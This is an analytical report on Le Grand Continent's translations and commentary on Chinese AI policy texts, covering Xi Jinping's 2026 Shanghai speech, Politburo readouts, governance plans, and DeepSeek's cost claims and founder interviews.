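# Le Grand Continent's translations and analyses of Chinese AI policy documents and speeches

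## The review and how it presents Chinese texts

Le Grand Continent is an online review of geopolitics, law and ideas based in Paris. It launched in April 2019 and has editions in French, German, Italian, Spanish and Polish. It publishes political documents from outside Europe in translation, with commentary, and has a series devoted to China. The series includes texts by Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party and president of China, along with Party resolutions and articles by ministers. It now also covers artificial intelligence, and the review publishes its own short analyses of Chinese AI companies and rules.

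Outsiders learn much of what they can about Chinese policy from official texts, because these texts are rarely debated openly inside China. The sinologist David Ownby made this point at a debate in Paris in November 2022, shortly after the Party's Twentieth Congress. According to the summary by Le Grand Continent (2022), Ownby had found little about the congress in Chinese media outside the official press, and had to turn to foreign outlets and to Chinese intellectuals living abroad. The official wording therefore matters a good deal, as does who chose it, released it and translated it into French.

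### The publisher and its readers

Gilles Gressani, Mathéo Malik and Pierre Ramond founded the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a think tank, in 2017, while they were students at the École normale supérieure in Paris. The think tank launched the review in 2019. Gressani directs it and Malik edits it. Both years appear in references to the review and are easily confused. AuréHAL's entry *Le Grand Continent*, a record in a French catalogue of research journals, has "2017-" after the publisher's name, so readers can mistake it for the review's own date. In his curriculum vitae, Gressani (2023) lists himself as president of the think tank since 2017 and director of the review since 2019.

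On its site, the Groupe d'études géopolitiques calls itself independent and says it aims to contribute to "the construction of a geopolitical Europe". It has an office in Brussels, publishes academic journals alongside the review, and addresses decision-makers as well as scholars and citizens. In its *Rapport d'activité 2022* (2023), it presented its work as an attempt to reshape European debate from Paris. It also says its "doctrine" publications allow it to "measure the depth or orient the vision" of leading decision-makers, which is a more ambitious purpose than translation. The collection treats a speech as evidence of how a leader thinks, and the commentator explains that thinking to Europeans.

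All the readership figures come from the publisher. According to the think tank's site, the review has more than 300,000 visitors a month and has had 13.4 million views in total, 71% of them from Europe. The page is undated, but it offers the 2022 report for download, so the numbers probably date from about that year. Gressani's curriculum vitae lists more than 30 million page views for the review, over 1,300 contributors and a print edition with Gallimard. Le Grand Continent also mentioned several hundred thousand readers in a reply to Sylvain Bourmeau, director of the French journal AOC. The editors had taken his article as insinuating that the review had ties to the far right, which the reply denied. None of these figures separates the Chinese texts from the rest.

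The language editions do not all carry the same articles. *Xi Jinping et le problème du Ciel* (2026), which discusses *tianxia*, the old Chinese idea of "all under heaven", has a French and a Spanish version. An article on AI by Chen Yixin, China's minister of State Security, came out in French on 21 September 2026 and in Italian the next day. The French edition is the safest place to look for Chinese material.

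### Where Chinese AI appears on the site

The editors sort articles by both format and theme. The formats include "Archives et discours" for documents and speeches, "Études" for longer studies, and "Brèves" for short pieces on the news. The themes include the series "Doctrines de la Chine de Xi Jinping" and "Numérique", which covers digital matters and contains the category "Puissances de l'IA" (the AI powers). "Doctrines" is also one of the main headings in the site's menu.

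Chinese AI falls between the last two. The page with Chen's article is labelled "Archives et discours" and "Doctrines de la Chine de Xi Jinping" but has no AI label, although the article is entirely about AI. The label "Puissances de l'IA" appears on pages such as *L'IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?* (Storchan, 2026), an interview with the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy that mentions China only in passing. Anyone who looks for Chinese AI policy only under the AI label may miss one of the main documents.

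The China series also varies in authorship and content. In 2022 the review named Ownby as the series' author. Ownby studies Chinese intellectuals. According to the notice for Ownby (2023), *L'essor de la Chine et les intellectuels publics chinois*, a book of lectures from the Collège de France, he has run the site Reading the China Dream since 2018, where he publishes English translations of Chinese thinkers who take part in current debates. The two documents that the review added in September and November 2026, from a minister and from the Party's Central Committee, bear Sacha Halter's name instead. The series also includes Western analysis, such as *Le nouveau plan quinquennal de Xi Jinping* (Thomas, Tsering and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what specialists at the Asia Society, an American institution, expected from a coming Party meeting. The series label therefore doesn't show whether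 a page contains a Chinese document or someone's view of Chinese politics, but the format label usually does.

### An annotated translation, part by part

An annotated translation is a translated text with an introduction and comments on its passages by an editor or specialist. A good example is *Le Parti resserre les rangs autour de Xi Jinping* (2026), which the review put online on 20 November 2026 with an estimated reading time of 97 minutes. It concerns a resolution on Party discipline that the Central Committee adopted on 29 October, at the end of its fifth plenum (the Party's term for a full meeting of the committee). Halter signs the page, but its metadata list Louis Puel as author, so catalogues and search engines may credit either man.

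The review chose the headline "The Party closes ranks around Xi Jinping", which is an interpretation. The resolution itself has a long official name that refers to the tireless pursuit of the Party's "self-governance" and does not mention Xi. In a two-sentence summary below the headline, the review promises a translation of the full text with commentary.

In the introduction that follows, Halter reads the resolution as a means of keeping the Central Committee in line during the year before the next Party Congress, due in autumn 2027, and as a sign that the leadership backs a fourth term for Xi as general secretary. Numbered notes give background for newcomers, including a definition of a plenum and a discussion of the relation between Party and state.

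In the first and most important note, Halter explains that the French text is the version the Chinese authorities released on 1 November through Xinhua, the state news agency, and he links to it. The French wording is therefore Beijing's, although the summary presents it as the review's translation. The review contributed the introduction and the commentary.

The Chinese slogan behind the resolution's title, *quanmian congyan zhidang*, means roughly "govern the Party strictly in every respect". The translators of the official French version added the idea of *self*-governance, rendering it as "autogouvernance intégrale du Parti avec rigueur". In a study of the official French edition of Xi's collected speeches, *The Governance of China*, Henry looked at the passages on military policy and treated the translation itself as a piece of rhetoric. Official French versions of AI texts call for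 the same caution, since a phrase may sound mild or technical because of how it was translated.

By contrast, Chen's article, *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), also under Halter's byline, appears to be translated from the Chinese. Its notes give names in Chinese characters, some with a romanised form, and the introduction places the original in *China cyberespace*, an outlet of the Chinese internet regulator, on 13 September. Halter's opening notes mention no official French or English version, and the byline lists no separate translator. The link leads to the regulator's home page, so readers who want to compare the two texts must search for the original. Here too the headline goes further than the document, since it refers to Xi's great fear but the author is his minister. The page's web address still has "the Party" where the headline now has "Xi".

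Comparing Halter's introduction with another shows how much the framing matters. David Cowhig posted *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), an English account of the ministry's AI warning, on his translation blog the day Chen's text came out. He begins with the number of Chinese who have used AI applications, over 500 million, then covers the dangers the ministry sees, including weapons, espionage and threats to Party rule. He then turns to "AI Plus", the state programme for spreading AI through the economy, and stresses that China means to advance on every front despite these dangers. Halter begins with the Western AI executives who had just called for a slowdown and with Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and remarks that European sovereignty in AI seems more threatened than ever. He then presents a Party worried above all about its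 grip on politics. Neither introduction is wrong, but a reader of Halter's alone would think more about the Party's fears and less about China's industrial drive.

Storchan's page on Yampolskiy shows how the review uses comments, though its subject is not Chinese. Storchan took Yampolskiy's April 2026 interview with a British podcast and set paragraphs of his own between the answers, some of which supply a fact or a reference while others argue with the speaker. When Yampolskiy says that China cares a great deal about safety, Storchan first quotes the Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control. He then adds that much of China's regulation aims at keeping content in line with Party doctrine, and that the army's efforts to develop military AI are well documented. These additions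 are useful because Ding's sentence alone would have left a rosier picture.

Comments can also contain errors. In his introduction, Storchan separates AI safety, the protection of people from a model's own dangerous behaviour, from AI security, the protection of models against attack and misuse. His first comment then places Yampolskiy in the security camp. But Yampolskiy describes a system that wipes out humanity through indifference, without any malicious user, which is a safety problem by Storchan's own definition. An attentive reader can catch this error because the interview appears next to the comment. When the document is Chinese, most readers can check the comment against the French translation but cannot check the translation against the original.

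### Who controls the wording

The Chinese AI material in the review and the sources behind it are of several kinds, and different people chose the wording in each.

A full speech is the text of a leader's address that the authorities release as complete. The leader and his drafters write it, and Party publishers decide when and how it circulates. Xi spoke in Beijing on 12 November 2026 for the 160th anniversary of the birth of Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Chinese republic. Eleven days later, according to Xinhua's *Publication d'un discours de Xi Jinping marquant le 160e anniversaire* (2026), the speech was on sale as a booklet from the People's Publishing House. The Party also exerts control by choosing which texts to collect. A research institute of its Central Committee picked the 134 texts for two volumes of Xi's writings on diplomacy. Xinhua's *Publication d'un recueil d'écrits de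 Xi Jinping sur la diplomatie* (2026) described these texts as his most important and fundamental on the subject, but a speech left out of the collection may have been just as revealing. Xi gave a key speech on AI in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Halter points out that Chen repeats phrases from it.

A readout is the official summary of a closed meeting, usually issued by Xinhua. It reports a leader's remarks without giving the full speech. Xinhua and the Party offices behind it control the wording, and nobody outside can tell what they left out. Many readouts cover study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of some two dozen members. At these sessions, an invited expert gives a lecture and Xi then gives his conclusions. Readouts can be hard to distinguish from speeches. *Translation Tag*, a list of Xi texts from the translation project of CSIS, a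 Washington think tank, includes a document from a 2013 study session on sea power. The Chinese title uses the word for speech (*jianghua*), the English title uses "remarks", and the project's own description uses "read-out". The sentences in such a text may be Xi's own or a summary of what he said, which matters when quoting him.

A state plan sets out goals and measures for a period or a field. Party and government bodies draft it collectively, and the body that issues it decides the final wording, so no phrase can be attributed to one person. The official French text on the fifteenth five-year plan (2026–2030), hosted by the state broadcaster CGTN, shows the tone. It opens with the achievements of the previous plan, describes that plan's course as out of the ordinary if not exceptional, and credits the Central Committee "around comrade Xi Jinping". Plans for AI governance, such as the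 one China's foreign ministry published in July 2025, are also of this kind.

An outlet that interviews a company's founder chooses the questions, the cuts and the setting, while the founder controls the answers. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had given only two such interviews by January 2025, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to the Reuters report in Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Waves' influence is clear in the first, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). The journalists introduce Liang as a "techno-otaku", or technology obsessive, put a slogan about doing "the most important and difficult thing" over the first part, and add a line from the film director François Truffaut that Liang's investment firm had quoted. The English translator notes in brackets that he could not confirm the Truffaut line. European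 readers therefore get Liang's words through an interviewer, an editor and at least one translator.

A data briefing is a short article in which a writer at the review explains a piece of news using figures or charts. One example is *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026), which covers Beijing's planned controls on the export of AI models and takes four minutes to read, compared with 27 for Chen's article with its commentary. Another is the review's piece on DeepSeek in January 2025. The review writes all the text of a briefing, but the figures usually come from outside sources, often the company or laboratory that the article is about.

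## Xi Jinping's speeches, Politburo readouts and state plans

Xi Jinping rarely speaks at length about AI in public. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in a *Forum* on his July 2026 Shanghai speech, organised by Stanford University's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, that his fullest remarks had until then come from Politburo study sessions. The main official texts of the past two years are the readout of an April 2025 study session, an international governance plan from July 2025, and the Shanghai speech. The readout was meant primarily for Chinese officials, and its theme is self-reliance. The plan and the speech were for foreigners, and the speech's theme is openness.

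### The study session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 Zheng Nanning, an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University who works on pattern recognition, lectured the Politburo on AI. The Politburo had held one earlier session on the subject, in 2018. That session came soon after the government published an AI development plan with targets as far out as 2030, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session. According to Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), no other science and technology topic has had two sessions.

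Xi wanted China to rely on itself, put practical applications first and use its "new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide", the state's capacity to direct laboratories, companies and money towards one goal. The introduction to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), highlights his call for better domestic chips and software and for the use of AI in scientific research. It also mentions new laws, regulations and monitoring of risks. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* quotes his demand for a "self-controlled" base of software and hardware, which it explains as independence from foreign suppliers. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, described this as more bad news for the American chip designer Nvidia. American export controls on advanced chips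 and chip-making equipment already limited what Nvidia could sell in China, and now Xi was also telling officials to favour Chinese suppliers.

An online post recommending *Xi Jinping's readout after an AI "study session"*, an analysis by the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes its description of the readout as one of the few statements on AI "direct from the General Secretary himself". That's a little generous, since Xi's words reach the reader through Xinhua's editors. But the analysis compares the 2025 readout with the one from 2018, which is a sound method because the two texts belong to the same genre, so a phrase that appears in only one of them is more likely to be significant.

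### Translating one headline

Le Grand Continent doesn't appear to have translated this readout. Several English versions exist, and even their headlines differ. The Chinese headline has three parts: *jianchi zili ziqiang* (persist in standing on one's own feet and making oneself strong), *tuchu yingyong daoxiang* (give prominence to applications) and *tuidong rengong zhineng jiankang youxu fazhan* (promote the healthy and orderly development of AI).

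CSET's headline has only "orderly development", although the Chinese directly below it in the PDF of the translation includes *jiankang* ("healthy"). CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* keeps both adjectives, as do Xinhua's own English reports, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), dated 27 April, and *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), dated 29 April. The two Xinhua reports differ, however, on self-reliance.

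| Version | *jianchi zili ziqiang* | *jiankang youxu* |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, 27 April | uphold self-reliance and self-strengthening | healthy, orderly |
| Xinhua, 29 April | achieve self-reliance and strength | healthy and orderly |
| CSET | persist in being self-reliant | orderly |
| CSIS | self-reliance and self-improvement | healthy and orderly |
| Sinocism | uphold self-reliance and self-strengthening | healthy and orderly |

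"Orderly" alone makes Xi sound mainly concerned with discipline. "Healthy" softens this, although in Party language healthy development also means development along a course the Party considers correct. Xi had already used the word at the 2018 session, as the title of DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) shows: "Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI". Because CSET's headline omits "healthy", someone who read only that headline might think the 2025 formula is newer than it is.

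The verb matters more in the other phrase, because to "uphold" self-reliance is to continue an existing policy, while to "achieve" it is to reach a goal China has not yet met. *Jianchi* is closer to "uphold". CSET's "self-reliant" omits the second half of the phrase, about becoming strong, and so suggests a country that wants to manage without foreign technology but not necessarily to lead. "Self-improvement", in the CSIS version, sounds like personal development. "Self-strengthening" is the most literal, but it is also the usual English name for the Qing dynasty's nineteenth-century campaign to build modern arsenals and shipyards, so some readers will be reminded of that.

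Le Grand Continent's French version of the second formula appears in a later text. *En lançant l'Organisation de coopération mondiale sur l'IA (WAICO), Pékin peut-il rivaliser* (2026), a briefing on the World AI Cooperation Organization, quotes Chinese state media on the new body's purpose, which includes the "développement sain et ordonné" of AI. A slogan from a Politburo meeting had by then become part of the official description of an international organisation. The French keeps both adjectives, but it is probably a translation of a translation, since the footnote leads to Xinhua's English report.

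### The action plan of July 2025

China's premier, Li Qiang, opened the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, highlights two announcements from that day. Li proposed the organisation that became WAICO, to be provisionally headquartered in Shanghai, and China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan.

The plan has thirteen points, on subjects such as digital infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards, safety and help for developing countries, and it gives the United Nations a central role. It is not binding, but it offers other governments a list of topics and a vocabulary, and most of its points are broad enough for almost any government to accept.

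A year later, in his Shanghai speech, Xi listed China's contributions to AI governance: his own Global AI Governance Initiative, a UN resolution on capacity-building, an action plan on the same subject, an initiative on international cooperation and WAICO. He left out the July 2025 plan. A single omission may mean little, but WAICO, which was proposed on the same day as the plan, got its own paragraph, and the review published a briefing on it once it existed.

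Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, describes two new documents that accompanied the 2026 conference: a plan for cooperation on AI development from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, and an initiative on governing AI agents from the internet regulator. The first refers to giving the Global South "global public scientific goods", and the second has a section on respect for different models of governance. China issues AI plans quickly, and a later speech by Xi is often the best clue to which of them still matter.

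### The speech of July 2026

Xi spoke at the conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. Xinhua released an official English version of the speech, Xi's *Full text* (2026), the same day. He opened with several questions, including "How to get along with thinking machines?", and then made four observations.

In the first, he asked countries to encourage open source, openness and sharing, and to spread AI through old and new industries. In the second, he called for AI that is "secure and controllable", with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it always under human control. In the third, he said AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations. In the fourth, he asked for a global framework based on consensus, with an important role for the United Nations. He also asked for help for developing countries so that AI does not create "new historical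 injustice".

In the second observation, Xi alluded to Washington without naming it. He said countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and should not place one country's security above that of others. The United States justifies its export controls on national security grounds, and a report carried by PBS treated the speech partly as a rebuke to Washington over its curbs on sharing technology.

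Xi also promised that over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes, set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, and give 30 countries access to an AI-based weather warning system called MAZU. That is an average of 1,000 training places a year for the whole developing world. In its WAICO briefing, Le Grand Continent quotes the offer in French as places for "formation et de perfectionnement spécialisées" (specialised training and further training). This sounds more like a professional course than the "seminar programs" of the official English, and a European reader could reasonably expect more from it. Xinhua's short French summary, *Xi Jinping présente quatre observations sur le développement et la gouvernance* (2026), omits the offer.

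Specialists disagree most about what Xi meant by control. Arcesati points out that *kekong*, "controllable", has long been common in Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. *Shikong*, "loss of control", is newer. Xi used it in January at a study session on future technologies in general, but she knows of no occasion before this speech when he applied it to AI specifically. She also notes that he distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks. Inherent risks arise inside the system, so the phrase could refer to flaws in a model's design, though she isn't convinced that Chinese leaders share Western safety researchers' worry about AI pursuing its own goals. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, used human control in a wider sense that includes preserving human judgement.

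Translation adds to the difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security. The official English uses "secure and controllable" in one place and "safe, secure and controllable" in another, while Xinhua's French summary uses "sûre et contrôlable". Neither the English nor the French makes clear whether Xi had accidents or attacks in mind.

In his September introduction to the article by the minister Chen Yixin, Halter wrote that China's leaders, unlike their American and European counterparts, had stayed discreet about the runaway development of AI. That may be fair for the weeks he was describing, but it is less fair for July, when Xi ended his remarks by asking for constant improvement in measures "to forestall loss of control".

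### A plan to ruin Silicon Valley?

The review published the speech on the day Xi gave it, under the title *La doctrine AI : le plan de Xi Jinping pour ruiner la Silicon Valley* ("Xi Jinping's plan to ruin Silicon Valley"). Xi mentions neither Silicon Valley nor any American company in the official text. He names the United States once, at the start, as the country where a group of young scholars first proposed the idea of artificial intelligence seventy years ago.

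Still, the title has some basis. American laboratories earn much of their money by selling access to closed models. Chinese companies give away open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, and customers who find these good enough may stop paying American laboratories. By encouraging open source, Xi is therefore backing a practice that hurts those laboratories, whatever his reasons. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees a rare chance for China to make the world dependent on its "stack" of chips, software and models, especially while cheap and open American alternatives are lacking. The timing also looked deliberate, since the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a powerful model, Kimi K3, to coincide with the conference. The model alarmed policymakers in Washington.

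Xi has kept to this line since. *Pourquoi la Chine mise sur l'open source dans la course à l'IA* (2026), credited to Kevin S. Xu on the review's site but to Ramona Bloj in the metadata, reports that an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries was the first of five proposals Xi made at their summit in India in September. Xu thinks it could weaken the West's place in world technology over the next decade. The United States is also the only plausible target of Xi's remark in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

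Other passages fit the title badly. Xi spends one sentence on open source, then several lines on factories, emerging industries and the spread of AI through the economy. He doesn't mention prices, market share or American profits. The second observation is also in tension with the first, since stronger controls on risk may make it harder to release powerful models to everyone. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. She adds that the cost of training ever larger models gives those companies their own reason to start charging.

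The speech as a whole supports the idea of a contest for influence, above all in developing countries, but it doesn't show an intention to bankrupt anyone. *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order*, a Reuters report by Chen, Hall and Baptista (2026), stays closer to the text by describing a challenge to American influence over the rules of AI. It still goes slightly further than Xi did when it says he urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. In the official English, that phrase follows a sentence about AI moving into the physical world, and the opportunity seems to be AI's general advance, which countries should use to encourage open source.

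The idea of a coming American collapse is easier to find in other authors than in Xi. In *China's AI Strategy: Encircling the Cities From the Countryside*, the scholar Di Dongsheng argues that America's "AI bubble" will burst and that China's AI industry is more resilient. The subtitle is Mao's formula for winning a war from the margins. The essay comes much closer to the review's headline than anything Xi said, but it isn't a statement of government policy.

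Warwick Powell, an adjunct professor at Queensland University of Technology and a columnist for the Chinese site Guancha, is sympathetic to Xi and makes the same economic argument. In *What Does Xi Jinping's Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?*, he says that OpenAI's valuation rests on hopes of monopoly, and that Chinese models of similar practical quality, which cost 5 to 10% as much, could destroy those hopes. He presents this as a weakness of the American model, not a Chinese plot. In his view, developing countries must choose between "techno-colonialism", in which a few American companies collect rent from everyone else, and a "Digital Westphalia", named after the 1648 peace associated with state sovereignty and non-interference. He credits Xi with rejecting technological monopolies. Xi doesn't mention monopolies in the official English text, so Powell, like the review's headline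 writer, gives the speech a more definite opponent than Xi did.

Powell thinks a country gains sovereignty by adopting Chinese AI, while Schaefer thinks it risks dependence. Powell has a point about the models, because nobody can take back weights that a country has already downloaded. But Schaefer's view is stronger on hardware, even on the evidence in Powell's own essay. Powell praises the way Huawei designs its chips and software to work together, and a country that builds its data centres around that combination will depend on Huawei for repairs, upgrades and new chips. He objects to this kind of lock-in when the supplier is Nvidia.

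Costigan is less interested in the effect on Silicon Valley than in how other countries may receive Xi's lines about cultural diversity. She writes that American officials are primed to dismiss them but aren't his audience. Leaders of countries without advanced AI laboratories, which is most of the world, may take them more seriously. She doubts that Beijing would keep to them when its own politics were at stake. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters. It is hard to imagine Beijing supporting that in the name of diversity.

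### What official texts can show

Official texts are good evidence of priorities. The Politburo's second session on AI and Xi's decision to open the conference himself show how high the subject ranks. The order of topics also indicates priorities. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observes in DigiChina's forum that leaders used to mention safety near the end of their remarks or in a brief list with other concerns, whereas in Shanghai Xi placed it second of four. She connects this with the progress of Chinese models, which are now close enough to the best American ones that their risks seem less remote.

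Officials and companies also learn from them which words are safe to use. Yiyi Lu, whom DigiChina cites on the purpose of study sessions, wrote in 2007 that the leadership uses the sessions to send signals to lower officials and build consensus. Lingua Sinica reports that provincial leaders across China quickly declared their agreement with Xi after the April 2025 session. Chen's article, which repeats phrases from the Shanghai speech, is an example of the same habit at ministerial level. Such declarations show that officials received the message, but an official can repeat a slogan without doing much about it.

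These texts contain almost no useful information about funding. Xi said in Shanghai that the core industries of China's "smart economy" were worth at least a trillion yuan, but that figure measures the size of the industries, not public spending. He gave no cost for the training places or the regional centres. The texts also contain no evidence of enforcement. Xi called for AI laws and the monitoring of technological risks in April 2025 and again, in similar terms, in July 2026, but neither text provides a way to judge what happened in between. Xiaomeng Lu judges that China still places only modest requirements on the general-purpose models that underlie AI applications.

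Disagreement among the leaders is even harder to see, because readouts don't include anyone's objections. Observers therefore look for clues elsewhere. Sinocism, for example, noticed that He Weidong, a Politburo member and vice-chairman of the military commission, was missing from the video of the April session, and took this as another sign that he was in trouble.

The policy on open models shows how much a public speech can leave out. When Xi praised openness in July 2026, the press was already reporting that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models. Arcesati couldn't tell whether the motive was fear of unsafe AI or of losing know-how. By October Beijing was preparing export controls, and Saillofest's article had a subheading about the possible end of China's large open-source models. Officials were probably already considering such limits when Xi spoke, but his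 speech gave no sign of it.

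## DeepSeek in January 2025: the cost figures and the founder's interviews

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The company released V3, a large language model, in December 2024 and R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by 17%, or about $600 billion, as investors panicked. This shock became known as the "DeepSeek moment". Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's estimate that training V3 had cost less than $6 million.

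Le Grand Continent's *DeepSeek* (2025), a three-minute briefing, came out on 25 January, two days before the crash. China had matched ChatGPT's performance for 7% of the cost, according to the Spanish edition's headline. The briefing is about V3 and doesn't mention R1.

### The 7% figure

DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million for V3. That is 7% of the almost $80 million that the research group Epoch AI estimated for training OpenAI's GPT-4.

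The $5.576 million comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which the review cites in a footnote. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip use by an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour. DeepSeek has its own data centres, so it did not actually pay this rent. The company also warned that the figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and trial experiments with designs, algorithms and data. Pajot (2025), in *A "DeepSeek Moment"?*, a memo for the French institute Ifri, adds that the figure also excludes payroll and the cost of the data centres themselves.

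Before the final training run, researchers test designs on a small scale, abandon many of them, and collect and clean the data. A development budget includes all of this work, which the company has to pay for even if the final run is cheap.

The review uses the word *entrenamiento* (training) in the body of the briefing, but in the summary it describes the 7% as a share of ChatGPT's "coste de desarrollo" (development cost) and credits "Pekín". Both changes are misleading. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, and Pajot found its ties to the Chinese authorities unclear. Officials had noticed the company, but their interest doesn't make V3 a state project. According to the Reuters report on Fidelity's site, they invited Liang to a symposium on government policy, where the state broadcaster filmed him among academics and heads of state-owned companies.

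The comparison with GPT-4 also makes DeepSeek's costs look more impressive. The review calls GPT-4 the latest version of OpenAI's model, although it dates from March 2023 and the briefing's own performance comparison includes the newer GPT-4o. Training had become cheaper for everyone in the meantime. The 7% figure is a fair rough ratio between the costs of the two training runs, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would have paid to train a similar model in late 2024.

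### Explanations for the low cost

The review contrasts V3 with Stargate, the American plan to spend $500 billion on data centres by 2029. It quotes Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, who had compared AI to Formula 1 and put the price of entry at $100 billion. It then gives three reasons why DeepSeek's model was both better and cheaper than GPT-4.

The first is Angela Zhang's argument in the *Financial Times* that American export controls had backfired by pushing Chinese companies to innovate. DeepSeek trained V3 in two months on the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China because of those controls. The second is that the whole field was improving fast. The programmer Simon Willison had found that 70 models did better than the original GPT-4. The third is a remark by Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, that AI as capable as humans was getting close, but this doesn't explain lower costs.

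The list leaves out the model's design. According to Pajot, DeepSeek divided its model into "expert" sub-models and activated only those needed for a given question. This design saves computation, and American competitors could copy it.

The review also repeats a forecast from *The Economist* that the fixed cost of developing models would fall while the cost of using them rose. *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, described a similar shift. Developers were moving from costly pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, to cheaper fine-tuning and longer reasoning before each answer. Longer reasoning uses more computing power for each question.

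ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: The View from China* includes a translation of a closed-door discussion on 26 January, in which dozens of Chinese researchers and investors concluded that demand for compute remained strong and that no company had enough. The next day Nvidia's shareholders sold on roughly the opposite assumption, though the shares later began to recover.

Pajot was more sceptical than the review about DeepSeek's achievement. He saw R1 as a significant optimisation of existing technology and thought the popular comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, was exaggerated. He noted that American researchers had built an open reasoning model for less than $50 and received almost no attention. He suspected that people were alarmed more by DeepSeek being Chinese than by its science.

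His treatment of the cost also has problems. He cites a specialised firm's claim that DeepSeek had 10,000 of Nvidia's better H100 chips, which would imply an investment of $1.6 billion, and he finds this more plausible than $6 million. But the two amounts measure different things, and $1.6 billion isn't the price of one model either, because a company can use its hardware for years and for many models. Pajot also attributes the $6 million figure to R1, although DeepSeek had published it for V3.

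Pajot is more careful about export controls. He argues that DeepSeek either got round them with clever engineering or had H100 chips it wasn't supposed to have. Either way, the controls look weaker than Washington hoped, but he adds that they may have limited how revolutionary the model could become. The review's briefing omits this last point.

Pajot also discusses distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI was then reviewing allegations that DeepSeek had distilled its models. If they were true, DeepSeek's low costs would depend partly on money OpenAI had already spent, and the 7% would be even less useful as a measure of efficiency. Pajot doesn't settle whether the allegations were true, but he notes that by early 2025 distillation had produced cheap copies of expensive models and nothing far superior to what was already on the market.

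### Liang's interviews with Waves

Le Grand Continent doesn't appear to have translated either of Liang's interviews, from May 2023 and July 2024. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, published in late 2024, is an annotated English translation of the second.

ChinaTalk puts its comments in brackets inside the answers and often prints the Chinese beside a striking phrase, which makes the translation easier to check. For instance, ChinaTalk gives two translations of the same Chinese phrase for the people that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, believes DeepSeek hired. They are "unfathomable geniuses" in the introduction and "inscrutable wizards" later on the same page.

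The comments are uneven in quality. When Liang says that DeepSeek became a "catfish" by accident, the translator suspects a reference to a television series by Wong Kar-wai. A simpler explanation is the "catfish effect", a common business expression in China for a newcomer who forces sluggish rivals to act. A longer, more useful comment argues that a bright person in their twenties can advance AI algorithms without the years of industry experience that chip manufacturing demands, and that China has many such people.

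Waves called the 2024 interview a tale of "Chinese Tech Idealism" and described Liang as one of the few people in Chinese technology who put right and wrong before profit and loss.

Liang mainly argued that "the real gap" between China and the United States in AI "is the difference between originality and imitation," not the one or two years people often cite. For thirty years, he said, Chinese companies had made money by applying other people's inventions. In his view, they had enough capital but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people for innovation. He also estimated that Chinese laboratories needed about twice the computing power because of weaker model designs and training methods, and double that because they used data less efficiently, or four times as much in all.

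His reasons for open release were mostly cultural. He argued that secrecy gives only temporary protection, that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that a company's lasting advantage is its team. He promised that DeepSeek wouldn't switch to closed models.

He denied hiring any wizards. The people who built V2, the model released in May 2024, were mostly recent graduates, doctoral students and others a few years out of university, and none had returned from abroad. He looked for passion and curiosity in candidates. Anyone on the team could use the company's chips without asking for approval.

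Liang complained that bans on shipments of advanced chips constrained the company. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said. Yao (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很"梁文锋"*, quotes the 2023 interview, in which Liang described how the company's stock of chips grew from a single card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. He said the main motive was curiosity, though outsiders might suspect a hidden business plan.

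An interview like this is good evidence of how a founder wants recruits, rivals and officials to see his company. It also contains promises that outsiders can check, for example by seeing whether DeepSeek still releases its weights or has raised money. But Liang can't establish why other Chinese companies imitate, and he had an interest in the answer because he was recruiting people who wanted to do original research.

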